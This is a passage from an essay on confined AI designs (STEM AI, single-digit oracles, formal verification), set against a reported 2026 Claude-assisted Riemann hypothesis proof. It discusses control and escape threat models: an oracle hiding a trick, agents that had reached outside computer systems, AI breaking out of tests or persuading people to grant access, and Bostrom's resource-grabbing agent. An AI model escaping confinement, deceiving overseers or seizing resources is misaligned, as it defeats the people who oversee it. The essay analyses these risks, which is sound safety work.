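How soon a confined system's benefits would arrive depends on experiments as well as ideas. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that physics is partly AI-proof because only experiments can decide between rival theories, and that less deductive sciences are even more so. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. A system that cut discovery to a week would get the drug to patients in about eight years instead of 12. Most candidate drugs fail during testing, so a system that chose better candidates could help more. People would still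 have to run the trials.

Hubinger also suggested that a STEM AI might give its owners a strategic lead or make whole-brain emulation possible. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Emulated researchers could do the alignment work that a STEM AI couldn't, and other people would have some idea of their values. But an emulation is about as complete a human model as anyone could build. Creating one would require the STEM AI to study the brain closely and somebody to test whether the copy behaved like the original. Overseers would have to leave much of that work to people or let the system work far outside its domain. A strategic lead would give a few people great power, which again raises Kumar and Garrabrant's question about values.

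Garrabrant needed less than this, because he thought a small chance of success was enough to justify research on systems without human models. Shah's estimate that his own approach was more than a hundred times as likely to work doesn't settle which approach the next researcher should join. Suppose that each doubling of an approach's researchers raises its chance of success by a fixed amount, which is a hundred times larger for Shah's approach. If 1,000 people work on Shah's approach and ten on Garrabrant's, one more person does about as much good on either. If only five work on Garrabrant's, the next person does more good there. This supports adding a few researchers to Garrabrant's approach, but not relying on it.

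### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters did not expect Alice's example to be solved so soon. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November covers the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a large family of related functions. He worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Anthropic made no public statement about the claim on 20 November, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

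Anthropic had floated on the stock market that same week, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) noted, so sceptics had reason to be suspicious. But nobody had to take Anthropic's word for the proof, because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their statement, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

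Mathematicians also ran their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It is about 76,000 lines long, and six kernels accepted it. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

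Mathematicians are further behind in understanding the argument. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of several AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses. AI also did much of the writing for two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis shortened by 99.6%"), nobody had yet fully reviewed those accounts, and nobody had documented a fundamental error in the original proof. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page explanation of the central argument, MeteoWeb reported.

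The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the $1 million prize, had not decided whether to award it. Its rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

### What a single digit would have given

If Alpöge's proof had come from a strict oracle, the verifier would have output a 1 and the thermite would have destroyed everything else, including the proof.

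| What people gained from the release | Would a 1 have been enough? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that the hypothesis is true | Yes |
| Theorems that others had proved on the assumption that it is true | Yes |
| A proof more than 200 times shorter | No |
| A method to try on other problems | No |
| A start on explaining why it is true | No |

A 1 would have been valuable to number theorists. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, they had proved large parts of their subject, and some results in computing, on the condition that the generalised hypothesis holds. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller used that assumption to justify a test for prime numbers. If the hypothesis holds, a computer can prove that a 300-digit number is prime by repeating a simple calculation with every whole number up to about 950,000. That proof is now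 unconditional. But computer scientists have had an efficient test that doesn't need the assumption since 2002, and programs that generate encryption keys usually rely on a few dozen random trials, so the change makes no practical difference to them.

The remaining entries in the table depend on access to the proof. Axiom announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to further families of functions. A sealed oracle would have given Axiom no method to extend. According to Root.cz, Axiom's version assumes three outside theorems, and somebody still has to confirm that the Lean code states them correctly. An oracle that returned only a digit would also have explained less than the full release did. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that even the full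 release doesn't answer the question "why?", which he considers the object of mathematics.

The oracle's restrictions would also have ruled out the collaboration. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude supplied technical steps beyond his command of the subject. They exchanged ideas for weeks through the kind of rich channel that Bob wanted to close.

### What the proof meant for AI safety

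Bob said that MIRI's mathematics doesn't depend on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. In the first two weeks, nobody appears to have reported an advance in AI safety that used the theorem. People who worry about AI safety instead discussed what the achievement implied about AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky said the hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a large stock of partly enriched uranium. Nobody could make a bomb from it yet, but the same process might soon produce material that could be used in one.

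If he is right, useful AI research on testable problems has a drawback that the dialogue doesn't mention. Developers can train a model and quickly measure how capable it is, but nobody has an equally good test for whether it has hidden aims. Systems that excel at checkable problems would then speed up work on making AI more powerful more than work on making it safe, much as Hubinger feared STEM AI might. A strict oracle would add less to this problem, because people could use its digits but couldn't learn its methods.

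Snider's *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Snider agreed that powerful AI is coming soon, but thought it lucky that superhuman research ability had arrived before AI could act freely in the wider world. A common objection to using AI for safety research is that any system clever enough to help would be too dangerous to trust. Claude had worked through an enormous proof for weeks, largely unsupervised, without giving up or breaking into anyone's computers. Snider saw this as evidence against the objection, and hoped Claude could be as persistent in studying how neural networks work internally.

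His evidence that Claude behaved well is mostly the absence of any report that it misbehaved. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had reached outside computer systems earlier in the same year. A commenter, Random Developer, suggested that if lasting alignment is impossible or far harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, an AI that can prove the hypothesis may be no use for alignment, though it would be an excellent assistant for people trying to build more powerful AI.

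In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an agent that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls. Claude needed no such resources, but that is little evidence about how Bostrom's agent, or the perfectly trained STEM AI that worried Hubinger, would behave. Both would pursue a mathematical goal without limit, whereas Claude is a general assistant whose training involved much besides mathematics.

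The year's other results fit Bob's diagnosis fairly well. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, described OpenAI's 722 manuscripts as solutions to well-known open problems. Mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, so the AI could start on the proofs. Defector calls good conjectures a limited resource, because mathematicians come up with new ones while struggling with old ones. Bob's field had few precise statements, so a machine that answers precise questions can't do much for it.

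Claude contributed ideas as well as steps. Alpöge's argument uses a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long it needed to be. A system that can do this might eventually help people frame theorems about AI. But Alice had already suggested letting the oracle propose theorems, and Bob replied that the oracle could hide a trick in whatever framework it offered.

### Software that comes with its theorems

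The dialogue doesn't consider software, where people often know which theorem they want. A cryptographic algorithm, for example, usually has a published standard, so programmers know what their code must compute before anyone looks for a proof. According to the Lean FRO, Microsoft Research reported in July 2026 on using Lean to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library Microsoft uses in its own products. Bob's complaint that MIRI spent its time thinking up theorems doesn't apply to Microsoft's engineers. Also in July 2026, Amazon's automated reasoning group made the largest donation the Lean FRO had ever received.

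Even the strict oracle could do this work. A company would write a program and a specification, and the oracle would submit a proof that the program meets the specification. If the verifier returned a 1, the company would install the program without having read anything from the AI. The controller that fills the water tank below 50 could get a 1, but the faulty one that fills it below 49 could not.

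A 0 would be much less helpful, because the company's engineers could not tell from it whether the program had a bug or where to look for one. An ordinary AI system can point to the faulty line and suggest a repair. The repair may be wrong, but the engineers can run the checker again.

Better software would also help with the danger Bob cares about. An AI system trying to break out of a test, or into a company's network, would find fewer flaws to exploit, and so would people using AI to attack. Claude's verification of open-source libraries brought errors to light, which is a clearer gain in security than anything that has followed from the Riemann proof. Verification can't stop an AI system from persuading someone to give it access, or a reckless company from releasing one. It therefore falls well short of a pivotal achievement, but calling it "useless" is too harsh.

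### Competition from general AI

In his talk on formal verification, Hatfield-Dodds said he expected narrow tools offered as a substitute for general AI to lose to it commercially. The main results of 2026 support him, because they came from general systems rather than confined ones. Alpöge and the teams that verified the libraries each used a version of Claude. But nobody has spent comparable sums on a confined system, so it is hard to judge whether one could compete.

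General systems also have a commercial advantage. Suppose a general model and a STEM-only model each cost $5bn to train and each earn $2bn from scientists. If the general model earns another $10bn from everyone else, its owner makes $7bn, while the owner of the STEM-only model loses $3bn. The STEM-only company would need much cheaper training, or customers willing to pay extra for a system that knows little about people.

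It is not yet known how well general systems will do outside abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof won't extend far beyond them, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In that case, AI companies might earn less than they hope from customers outside those fields, and a specialised tool would be at less of a disadvantage.

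AI for formal methods is the least threatened by this competition. Its safety claim is about the software, so a company can use the best general model available and still check the proof. Better general models also make the method cheaper. STEM AI and the strict oracle depend on limiting the AI system, so their owners give up some capabilities that customers would pay for.

Shah's preference for steering AI towards physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing, would give up less than either. A company or a research funder could follow it without keeping human writing out of the training data. The resulting systems would still know a lot about people, but they would get less practice at influencing them. Other companies could still train AI to sell as well as possible.

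Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argued in 2025 that developers should build powerful AI tools but not systems that combine high intelligence, broad ability and high autonomy. He proposed that governments enforce this with limits on computing power and stricter legal liability. Under such rules, a STEM AI would not have to outsell general AI, because nobody could legally sell the most capable and autonomous kind.

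Aguirre's proposal restricts less than Hubinger's, since its tools could still know a great deal about people. But it would require far more of governments, which would have to agree on the limits and enforce them against companies with much to lose. ARIA's experience is not encouraging, since it had to drop a plan that assumed developers might hold back their most dangerous models.
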